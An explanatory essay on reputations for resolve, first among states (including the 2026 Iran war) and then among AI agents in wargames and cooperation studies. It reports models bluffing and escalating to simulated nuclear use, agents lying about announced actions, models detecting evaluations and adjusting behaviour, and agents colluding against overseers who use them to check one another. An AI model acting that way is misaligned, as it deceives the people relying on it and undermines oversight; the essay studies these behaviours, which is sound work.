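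In the dispute records, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that states that yielded faced more challenges, mainly in disputes like the one they had lost. This suggests that fighting for reputation might be worthwhile only if a government expects more disputes of the same kind, with opponents who are watching. The government also needs to estimate its losses from fighting correctly. In the earlier island example, fighting with losses of 10 was worthwhile only if the defender would lose more than about 27 in each later challenge. If the losses from fighting turn out to be 20, that figure rises to about 58. Governments often underestimate their losses in a war, and a small war fought for reputation leaves little room for error.

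The stand also has to be informative, meaning that a less resolute government would have avoided it. In Sartori's model of changing resolve, a state has more reason to build a reputation when it expects its resolve may decline. A country with a popular president and a growing army might fight now so that rivals hesitate later, when it has neither. This strategy fails if the war itself causes the decline.

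Finally, there must be no way short of war to limit the damage of backing down, and the opponent may be able to provide one. *Untying Hands* (2022) reports an experiment on three ways an opponent can respond to a leader's public threat: issuing a counterthreat, offering reassurance, or appealing to norms of proper conduct. These can reduce the public's disapproval of a leader who backs down and the damage people expect to the country's reputation. Kennedy did something similar for Khrushchev in October 1962 by promising not to invade Cuba, which let Khrushchev say that he had withdrawn the missiles because Cuba was safe. An opponent has good reason to offer such help if it wants a peaceful outcome, but not if it wants to humiliate the other side.

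### Wars that use up resolve

Schwartz (2022), in *Dovish Reputation Theory*, argues that fighting can make a country war-weary and so less willing to fight in future. Foreign governments may notice the signs and lower their opinion of its resolve, even though it did not back down. This challenges the usual assumption behind arguments for standing firm, that a war reveals how resolved a country is without changing it.

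The worked example, in which expected resistance was about 0.75 after a stand and 0.47 after a retreat, shows how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose that a costly war makes both resolute and less resolute defenders less likely to stand firm the next time, by a proportion w, and that observers know this. Expected resistance after the war is then

0.746 × (1 − w).

If w is 0.13, the defender has gained nothing by fighting, because expected resistance is back to its original 0.65. If w is more than about 0.37, observers expect less resistance than they would have after a retreat.

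Schwartz tested his theory with survey experiments on the public and on members of the British Parliament, statistical analyses of parties' election manifestos and of militarised disputes, and case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq war. Contrary to Press and Mercer, he found that backing down does hurt a state's reputation for resolve, all else being equal. But he also found that past fighting can reduce a country's later resolve, and that the damage from visible war-weariness can equal or exceed the benefit of not backing down, which means that w in the example can reach 0.37.

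According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, which funded part of the research, Schwartz expects war-weariness to be more likely under any of four conditions:

- the government fights to change another country's regime, rather than to restrain its aggression abroad;
- the war involves few direct security interests;
- it costs many lives or a lot of money;
- it ends in defeat.

A country can win a war and still be less willing to fight the next one. Britain and France won the First World War, but the memory of their losses made both governments desperate to avoid another war in 1938. An observer who judged them only by their firmness in 1914 would have expected them to resist Hitler more at Munich than they did.

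War-weariness does not always keep a country from fighting, however. Britain and France still went to war in 1939. The United States sent half a million troops to the Gulf 15 years after the fall of Saigon, to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Either the weariness had faded by then, or it applied mainly to long wars against insurgents. Observers therefore have the same difficulty as they do after a retreat in judging whether a country's behavior in one conflict predicts its behavior in another. A public that refuses to fight another war of regime change may still be willing to defend an ally.

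It is also uncertain how well foreign governments can detect weariness. An experimenter can tell participants that a country is weary, but a government has to judge this from polls, elections and protests. Opponents may overestimate weariness, as Milošević perhaps did before NATO bombed Yugoslavia. A leader who knows that rivals think the country is weary also has a motive to prove them wrong, as Ford did.

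### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and according to one account, reputation played a part in the decision. Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, recalled that Trump had promised to back Iranian protesters about two months before the attack, but that no action had followed. In an interview quoted by the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, she said she thought this had stayed "in the back of his mind". She expected the war to strengthen deterrence because others would now believe that the United States would act when it said it would.

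Schadlow was describing a reputation for honesty as much as one for resolve, since the alleged damage came from a broken promise. She was also no longer in office, and she allowed that deterrence might be an effect of the attack rather than its purpose. Trump gave another reason in a speech on 11 November, when he recalled the 1983 bombing of the American barracks in Beirut and said that Iran had been waging war on the United States since 1979 (Hagestrom, 2026, *Trump defends Iran war during Veterans Day address*). That is an argument for retaliation, which can lead to war even if leaders don't care what China or Russia will infer.

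The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that talks had stalled and that both sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than at first. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, while Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz and was still taking responsibility for attacks on ships there.

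Schwartz's four conditions give a mixed picture:

| Condition | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aim of regime change | The first strikes killed the supreme leader; Trump said in November that the regime was collapsing |
| Few direct security interests | Disputed; Trump presents Iran as a long-standing attacker of Americans |
| Heavy costs | 18 American deaths by Trump's count in November; 81 aircraft destroyed or damaged by 5 October, many of them drones |
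| Defeat | Undecided; Trump says the United States has won but still wants "total victory" |

The aircraft count comes from the Congressional Research Service, cited by Bickerton (2026) in *US F-16 crashes near Iran*. American deaths are few compared with Vietnam or Iraq, so if the public does tire of this war, the money spent, the disruption to oil supplies or the lack of a clear result may matter more than casualties.

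Even single losses are hard to interpret at first. When an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, an Iranian news agency credited Iranian air defences. Two days later the US military said that another American aircraft had probably brought it down through "incorrect targeting" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Such an accident may add to weariness at home, but foreign governments learn nothing about American resolve from it.

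Polls in March already showed fairly strong opposition to the war among Americans. This is poor evidence of war-weariness, because the war had hardly begun and many of those people may just have disagreed with it. Weariness in Schwartz's sense would make people less willing to use force in other disputes, such as one over Taiwan, where they had been willing before.

The government's conduct is ambiguous too. In October it reduced its troops in the Middle East while indirect talks continued (CBS News, *Iran War Updates*). A tired government might do this, but so might one that believed its ships and aircraft were enough. In November Trump said he would not hesitate to attack again and dismissed the need for a deal (Benari 2026, *Trump warns he could strike Iran again with no hesitation*), but he would have reason to say so whether or not he meant it.

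Iran may also be holding out for reasons unrelated to American resolve. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 6 December that there was "no trust" between the two sides. This was a negotiating statement, but it is consistent with the research on assurances. The United States had attacked Iran and killed its leader, so Iranian officials could be sure that Washington was willing to use force and still doubt that an agreement would protect them.

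Nobody outside the Chinese and Russian governments knows what their leaders have concluded. They could be focusing on the fact that the United States attacked a large country and killed its leader, or on the fact that months later it still hadn't reopened the strait securely or obtained a settlement. They could also be paying more attention to how many missiles and aircraft it has left, as Press would expect. If China became bolder over Taiwan in the next few years, either a loss of American weapons or a loss of American will could plausibly explain it.

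## How AI agents use records of each other's conduct

Historians rarely learn how a leader reached a judgement about a rival. Researchers who experiment with AI agents can record every move an agent makes and the reasons it writes down, although those reasons may not be what produced the move. A large language model is a program that has learned to write text, including plans and arguments, from vast amounts of existing text. A language-model agent is such a model working towards a goal over many steps with little human direction, for example by negotiating with other agents.

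Agents that deal with each other repeatedly build up records, so an agent that backs down might also find that others doubt its later threats. But most of the relevant experiments test whether agents cooperate or keep their word.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports the experiment closest to the debate about states. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

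In every turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. They assessed the situation and rated the opponent's credibility.
2. They forecast the opponent's next action.
3. They announced an intended action and separately chose a real one, which did not have to match.

The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, but each could see what the other had announced and done in the previous five turns. Serious deceptions stayed visible for longer.

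The models gave two ratings. "Immediate" credibility was about whether the opponent's recent actions matched its announcements. "Resolve" was about whether it followed through on its threats and stated objectives. The table shows how often each model's opponents gave it the highest and lowest ratings:

| Model | Actions that matched the announcement | Immediate: highly credible | Immediate: not credible | Resolve: highly credible | Resolve: not credible |
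|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 51% | 8% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 52% | 9% | 51% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% | 26% | 20% |

Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, and opponents rated it much lower, so the ratings seem to reflect the record. But even the "resolve" rating is closer to a reputation for honesty than for resolve, because a player that promises restraint and then holds back has followed through without showing resolve.

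GPT-5.2 often behaved this way when a game had no deadline, and it lost all four such games against the other models. Payne argues that opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond forcefully. A simpler explanation may be that, under the rules, the side that took the more escalatory action each turn gained territory, so a restrained player would have lost ground even if its opponent had ignored its record. GPT-5.2's rating for resolve was 51% across all its games but 43% in those without a deadline, slightly below Claude's 46%.

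At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at middle levels, where the nuclear options began, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An opponent should therefore have trusted its announcements about minor moves but not major ones. According to Payne, opponents failed to adapt, although they could see the pattern in the histories they received.

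### When a deadline changed the stakes

Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 played eight of these games and won six. It escalated much further in them than in its games without a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in all eight, compared with 17% of the others.

Opponents that relied on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint made serious mistakes. By turn 11 of one 12-turn game, Claude had almost 4 of the 5 points it needed for outright victory. GPT-5.2 had previously made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities, which won it the game under the scoring rules.

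Gemini made a similar mistake in a 20-turn game. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional attack. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's pattern of doing less than it said and forecast another conventional attack for turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and the simulation's random accidents then escalated them to all-out nuclear war.

These cases bear directly on Press's current calculus theory. Both players knew the deadline and could see who was losing. An opponent that judged GPT-5.2 by its present interests would have noticed that it had little to lose by escalating in the final turns. Its past conduct wrongly suggested that it would not escalate, even though it faced the same opponent in the same dispute.

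The cases support Press's reasoning about what makes a threat credible, but they contradict his description of how decision-makers think. The agents repeatedly referred to past conduct and gave it too much weight, even though they had noticed the danger of doing so. In the 12-turn game, Claude wrote that "desperation may override those constraints" but still forecast too little escalation.

The simulation encouraged this attention to the record by showing each model its opponent's history every turn and asking it to rate the opponent's credibility before choosing an action. The experiment therefore cannot show whether agents would look for the record if they weren't given it, a limitation it shares with the conjoint survey of Americans.

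In games with a deadline, opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible 67% of the time, so they had partly adjusted to its change in behaviour. Payne also notes that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. In one of these scenarios, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

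### Why no model made a concession

In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

Some of the models' written reasoning resembles Schelling's. In one game, Claude justified a major escalation by arguing that, if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". But the instructions for that scenario had already told the declining power that backing down would trigger a cascade of challenges around the world. Another scenario included a warning that allies would defect. The models may have been repeating their instructions, so their reasoning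 is weak evidence that they would link commitments on their own. Conceding also lost territory under the scoring rules, regardless of what anyone inferred from it.

A later wargame suggests how much the instructions can matter. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war in two versions of the game, including one that gave one side extra nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Each version ran only a few times. The players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so it is unclear from the comparison which design difference mattered.

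Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. This rests on the three games in which a model played itself:

| Players | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Two copies of Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude game fits Payne's conclusion, but the other two games do not. The GPT-5.2 players believed each other and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, while the Gemini players distrusted each other and escalated at once. Payne also suggests, more plausibly, that the effect of credibility depends on what each side believes the other is committed to. Two players who believe each other's promises of restraint have less to fear than two who believe each other's threats.

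The results for threats are just as hard to interpret. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of the 285 conditional threats in the tournament. They did so after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's, although Payne found that GPT-5.2 often failed to back its threats with action. The similar rates might mean that a record of following through made little difference. But Claude issued only 34 conditional threats, so its true success rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower, and the two models made their threats in different situations.

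Repeating the games might also have changed the results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models the same nuclear policy questions five times each. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that governments should not use language-model wargames to inform policy or crisis planning without an auditable case that doing so is safe.

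### Learning from how a partner treated others

Payne's players learned about an opponent by dealing with it directly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether agents also learn from a partner's dealings with others, though in games about cooperation. Six models, each instructed to maximise its own points, played four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate.

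In one of these games, the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player that defects against a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the other with nothing. In a single round, a selfish player should defect. In the repeated version, there was always an 80% chance of another round, so a game lasted five rounds on average. A player whose partner cooperates until someone defects can expect

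5 × 2 = 10

points from cooperating throughout, but only

3 + 4 × 1 = 7

from defecting. Cooperation is then in its own interest. The same calculation holds if the player meets a new partner each round, as long as the new partners can see its record and refuse to cooperate with defectors.

In practice, the agents cooperated much less when their partners changed. The scores below average all four games, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

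| What the agents knew | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round, no history | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, with that partner's recent history | 0.32 |
| The same, plus the histories of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |

Information about third parties was therefore useful, but less so than direct experience. This resembles the pattern in the dispute records, where countries outside a dispute seemed to learn less from it than those involved. An agent that keeps the same partner can also punish a defection itself, while one whose partners change has to rely on strangers to do so.

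Agents scored slightly lower when they had the extra history in the last row, although the drop is within the range that the margins of error make uncertain. The history should have helped them explain a partner's behaviour. A partner who defected against a known cheat may have been responding to the situation by punishing the cheat, while one who defected against a reliable cooperator looks selfish. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

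The agents also gave little credit for good conduct. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, and they defected between 80% and 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. If agents treated resolve the same way, backing down would damage a reputation and standing firm would do little to build one, but these games didn't test this because they contained no threats to resist.

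Agents have even less to learn from in a simpler conflict game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. War broke out in 65% of games, and in 42.5% when agents could exchange public messages. Without messages, nearly all the wars began in the first period, before either side had a record. Pairs that got through it almost always stayed at peace. A history of restraint may have reassured them, or those agents may have been peaceful from the start.

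### Announcements that some agents take literally

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents keep their word. Groups of five played six different games for ten rounds. In each round, the agents made a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. Afterwards they saw what everyone had announced and done, and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

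Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. The difference was clearest in a game about a shared restaurant bill, in which each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 announced cheap meals at first and ordered expensive ones. When a single Llama agent announced first in a group of four others, the average payoffs were:

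| The other four agents | Llama's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

Llama did worse still when it announced last, after hearing the others' announcements. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, although Llama could see after every round what the others had actually ordered. The incentive for honesty in Sartori's theory is weak if the victims keep acting on a bluffer's announcements.

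GPT-5.2 and Claude became honest with each other. In the first round, both usually announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive meals truthfully, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale. They had gained a reputation for honesty, but their payoffs did not improve because they still behaved selfishly.

Honesty in one game was also a poor guide to honesty in another. Claude never broke its word in a game that rewarded everyone for matching each other's effort, but broke it 62% of the time in one where somebody had to take a loss for the whole group. An observer who used Claude's record in the first game to predict its conduct in the second would have been badly misled. Shi and colleagues did not carry records between games, so their results cannot show whether other agents would make this mistake.

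### The missing test of resolve

None of these experiments isolates a reputation for resolve:

| Experiment | What it mainly measures | Why it says little about giving in to threats |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Honesty, with some evidence on resolve | No player made a concession |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Cooperation | The games contain no threats |
| Shi and colleagues | Honesty | Agents announce their own plans and do not threaten each other |
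| Chupilkin | Cooperation | The first attack ends the game |

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether an AI agent that gives in to a threat receives more threats afterwards. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) comes close. It uses stories in which someone threatens a target who may give in or refuse, such as one where a man with a reputation for unscrupulous business presses a mayor for a city contract. To measure the effect of reputation, researchers would also have to show new agents how the target responded and count how many of them then threatened it.

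A researcher could adapt Tingley and Walter's game with students to AI agents, telling half the challengers that a defender had yielded to its last threat and the other half that it had refused, while keeping the defender's power and stakes the same. Detecting a rise in threats from 40% to 50% would take about 390 independent decisions in each group, far fewer than the more than 50,000 decisions *CoopEval* collected. But if every decision came from the same model, the results would mainly be evidence about that model.

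An experiment would test Press's claim more fairly if it left the record in a file that challengers could choose to open, instead of showing it to everyone. Changing the issue or the stakes between disputes would measure whether reputation carries over from one dispute to the next, which the students' game could not measure.

Researchers would also need to control what else challengers can learn about the defender. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) shows that a defender in the chain-store game has less reason to fight early challengers if public information about its type arrives in every period. Even a very patient defender may then fail to deter every early challenger, however long the game lasts. AI agents could face this situation often, because others may be able to read their instructions or test copies of them before deciding whether to threaten them.

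## How copying and inspection change an AI agent's reputation

A government has one foreign policy at a time, and foreign observers judge it largely by its actions. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, other parties may be able to read the model's rules before they deal with it, and its owner may be able to rename it after a failure. These differences affect what observers can learn from a retreat. Most claims about these effects rest on argument. The available evidence comes from games between programs and from early markets for AI agents, and little of it concerns threats.

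### One record for a thousand instances

An instance is one running copy of a model. Instances of the same model share its trained dispositions, so anyone who sees one instance give in to a threat learns something about how the others might behave.

Suppose that standing firm costs an agent 10 units now, and that a visible retreat costs 0.4 units in each later encounter because the other side pushes harder. A single agent should stand firm only if it expects more than

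10 / 0.4 = 25

later encounters. Now suppose that 1,000 instances are running and each expects just one. A retreat by any of them would cost the whole group 400 units, so standing firm seems well worth 10.

The other side may reason in the same way. If two widely used models meet in a dispute, each would lose 10 by standing firm and 400 by yielding, so neither yields, even over something worth 1. They could avoid this by settling in private, since others learn only from a retreat they can see, but a public log of every deal would make that harder.

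This is Schelling's argument about commitments, applied to instances of an AI agent with invented figures. The argument holds even if observers carry over very little from one dispute to another. If they applied only 3% of what they learned from a retreat to other instances, the group would still lose 12 units.

The loss would probably be smaller than this. Instances have different owners and instructions, so a retreat by an airline's refund agent may reveal little about a bank's negotiating agent that runs on the same model. Even instances with identical instructions can behave differently, as the models' inconsistent answers in the nuclear policy benchmark showed.

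Observers also learn less from each new dispute as the record grows. If a model has stood firm in 900 of 1,000 logged disputes, one more retreat lowers its rate from 90% to 89.9%, which would give challengers little encouragement. Training the model to yield more often, however, would change its conduct in all later disputes. The copying argument is therefore more relevant to a developer deciding how a model should generally respond to threats than to an instance deciding whether to yield in a single dispute.

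Developers and users may disagree about that decision. If an instance stands firm in a dispute, its owner loses 10 units and saves only 0.4 in its own next encounter, while other owners save the remaining 399.6. Each owner therefore has a reason to instruct its agent to yield and let the others build the reputation. A state has less of this problem because one government weighs the losses from fighting against the benefits to all its commitments.

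Copying also lets challengers test an agent's resolve without waiting for it to back down in a real dispute. Anyone with access to the model can threaten a private copy 1,000 times and count how often it gives in. The result may be misleading if the challenger does not know the real agent's instructions or if the copy detects the test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research in which language models recognised evaluations and adjusted their behaviour.

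### Reading the policy instead of the record

A challenger that can read an agent's policy, meaning the code, instructions or rules it follows, has less need to test the agent or study its record. Suppose a shop publishes a rule that its agent refunds any complaint under $50 without argument and contests every larger one. When the agent refunds a $30 complaint, a customer with a $500 complaint learns nothing new. Yielding under such a rule therefore doesn't damage the agent's reputation for resolve in other disputes, provided that challengers believe the rule. McNaughton wanted to limit the damage from Vietnam in a similar way, but he could only publicise what made the country a special case and hope that other governments agreed.

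Within the class, the rule may invite more demands, since any customer who reads it knows that a false complaint for $49 will succeed.

Readable policies can also make cooperation possible between parties with no record at all. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined players who submit computer programs to act for them, where each program can read the others. Take the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with 2 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose both players submit this program:

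- if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate;
- otherwise, defect.

Both players earn 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. The players meet only once, so the threat of defection deters switching, as the risk of a damaged reputation would in a repeated game.

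A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because an extra space in one copy would make both players defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

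Another kind of program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes other pairings whose outcomes are the opposite of what one might expect. An agent that can read another's policy may therefore still fail to predict what it will do.

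Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well AI models make such predictions in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers had scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that made random choices. However, these strategies were short programs, while a language-model agent's behavior also depends on billions of numerical settings that nobody can read as rules, and the agent may not follow its written instructions.

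### What can go wrong with readable policies

The policy an agent shows may not be the one it runs. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs, study their opponents' previous programs and rewrite their own over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive put feints into their code but earned little more than their opponents. This is mildly reassuring about misleading code, but the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent shows one program and runs another, because the programs shown were always the ones that ran.

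In practice, agents may more often have only partial access to one another. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that an agent may only be able to question another model, or may know only which company made it. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, programs cooperated more when given more information about each other. But this cooperation represented AI agents colluding against people who use the agents to check one another's work, so Duclaux and colleagues see the result as a reason to control what agents can learn about each other.

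Outsiders can also lose when companies make commitments that others can read. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on conditional promises, gives the example of sellers that promise to match any competitor's price. A seller that cuts its price then gains no customers, because its rivals match the cut at once, so they can all keep charging the monopoly price.

Cooperation can also be unfair. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the example, that minimum is 1. Suppose player A cooperates 60% of the time and player B always does. A's expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, while B's is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. B still accepts, because A's program will defect if B submits anything else, leaving B with at most 1. The theorem does not determine which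 outcome the players will reach, but a player that could publish an unchangeable program first would have a strong advantage.

An extortionist could use the same logic. Suppose an attacker can destroy data worth 10 to its owner, would lose 1 by doing so, and demands 3. The owner might refuse, since the attacker gains nothing by carrying out the threat. But if the attacker first publishes a program that nobody can stop and that will destroy the data unless paid, the owner does better to pay. A published rule never to pay would protect the owner only if the attacker read it before committing. If both publish at the same moment, the program destroys the data and they lose 11 in total.

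### Starting again under a new name

A logged history constrains an agent only if the agent cannot abandon it. This requires persistent identity, a lasting link between a record and the agent or owner responsible for it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed what happens without this link, taking the case of internet users who could change their names for free.

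In one model, players meet random partners in a prisoner's dilemma and can see each partner's full history under its current name. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1. If one player cheats a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can cooperate when names are fixed, because later partners punish cheaters. But a player who can change names freely can cheat, return as a newcomer and cheat again.

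One solution is for newcomers to accept bad treatment from established players. A player who cheats and then changes its name gains 1 in the current round but loses 2 when it next meets an established player, because it gets −1 instead of 1. This brings no net gain if the player is at least 50% likely to stay for another round. Honest newcomers also suffer, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement achieves much more cooperation if a few players are malicious or make mistakes.

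They also considered entry fees, which deter name changes but exclude people who would gain little from taking part. They preferred a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community without revealing their identity.

Their model is about cooperation, but the argument also applies to resolve. In the worked example, 70 of 200 defenders retreated, and challengers then gave each of those 70 a 0.47 probability of resisting. If all 70 take new names and mix with 200 genuine newcomers, challengers cannot tell the two groups apart and give every agent a probability of 0.60. The agents that retreated recover most of what they lost, while the probability for genuine newcomers falls from 0.65. A newcomer might then have to win a few fights before anyone took its threats seriously, which resembles the way rivals test new leaders.

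### When a good reputation is worth spending

A better reputation can also make cheating more attractive. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent whose customers trust it with more business as its rating improves and its track record grows. In each period, the agent can serve them honestly for a fee, or take much of what they entrusted to it and start again with a damaged or empty record.

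Let f be the fee per unit of business, θ the share the agent can take by cheating, and β the weight it gives to income one period later. If reputations change slowly and the agent has put down no deposit, temptation rises with reputation when

θ > f / (1 − β).

The right-hand side is the value of all future fees on one unit of business. Gatta and colleagues mostly use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06. With β = 0.9, future fees are worth 0.6, so temptation rises with reputation. With β = 0.95, they are worth 1.2, and a better reputation makes the agent more honest.

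The table applies the case of β = 0.9 to two agents that would each lose 5 by starting again. It ignores the small amount they could earn afterwards:

| Business entrusted to the agent | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7 − 5 = 2 | Stay honest |
| 100 | 60 | 70 − 5 = 65 | Cheat |

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can reverse the second result. With a deposit of 20, cheating is worth 45. Tying up the money might cost the agent 0.6 per period, which would lower the value of honesty from 60 to 54, but honesty would still be the better choice. The model also implies that honest agents put less effort into their work as the required deposit grows.

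Gatta and colleagues find that forcing a cheat to start over with no track record generally deters cheating better than lowering its rating and letting it keep its name, because its long record under that name still attracts customers. A persistent identity therefore helps deter cheating only if misconduct damages its record enough.

These results come from a theoretical model of honest service. By analogy, an agent whose threats everyone believes could use that trust to make one very large bluff and then disappear. Sartori's incentive for honesty would then fail, because the bluffer would no longer need to be believed under its old name.

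### Does a retrained model keep its record?

A company can replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing the agent's name. Observers who rely on the old record may then expect conduct that the new model has never shown. A change of leader creates a similar problem, but an agent's model, instructions and owner can change separately, and each affects how the agent behaves.

A tester could partly measure how much of the record should carry over by giving the old and new versions the same disputes and counting how often they respond alike. If they nearly always do, the old record is still good evidence. Without such a test, an observer would do better to discount the old record, as the *AgentReputation* framework (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) does for old evidence in general by giving recent work more weight.

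Existing systems mostly attach an agent's record to its name. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for registering AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. A later version lets the owner edit an agent's registration file or transfer the whole identity to somebody else. A developer objected in the standard's discussion forum that the identity does not include the language model, although the model strongly affects how the agent behaves. A buyer could therefore acquire the record of a firm, honest agent and run a different model under the same identity.

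### What the registries record

The standard has three parts: a registry of identities, a registry of customer feedback, and a registry of independent checks, in which a validator repeats the agent's work or secure hardware vouches for how it was done. The checks could help to show that an agent runs the policy it displays. But Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working registry of checks on the three blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026. The other two registries were in heavy use, with more than 170,000 agents, but contained little reliable information:

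| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six cents. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent that bases payments on reputation scores could risk an unlimited amount, and proposes spending limits that fake identities cannot raise. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that no central authority governs agents on the open internet. They list standards for agent identity among the things that are still missing.

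Even accurate registries would contain little information about resolve. Xiong and colleagues describe feedback tags for measures such as uptime and success rate. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as a public, verifiable history of reliability, and describe a ledger of completed tasks, resources used, deadlines, constraints and quality. They warn that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only easy work.

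*AgentReputation* addresses a problem similar to deciding whether an agent's resolve in one dispute predicts its resolve in another. It keeps a separate record for each type of task, so 500 successful debugging jobs do not count as evidence that an agent can audit security. A similar registry for resolve could separate disputes over price from disputes over data, but it would have to record what each side demanded and threatened, what was at stake, and who backed down.

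A reliability score could even penalise firmness. An agent that refuses a customer's threat and lets the deal collapse leaves the task unfinished and probably gets an angry review, while one that gives in completes the task and satisfies the customer. Agents that compete for good scores would have a reason to yield. A registry that published every retreat would instead give them a reason to hold firm, making the stand-offs that the copying argument predicts more likely.
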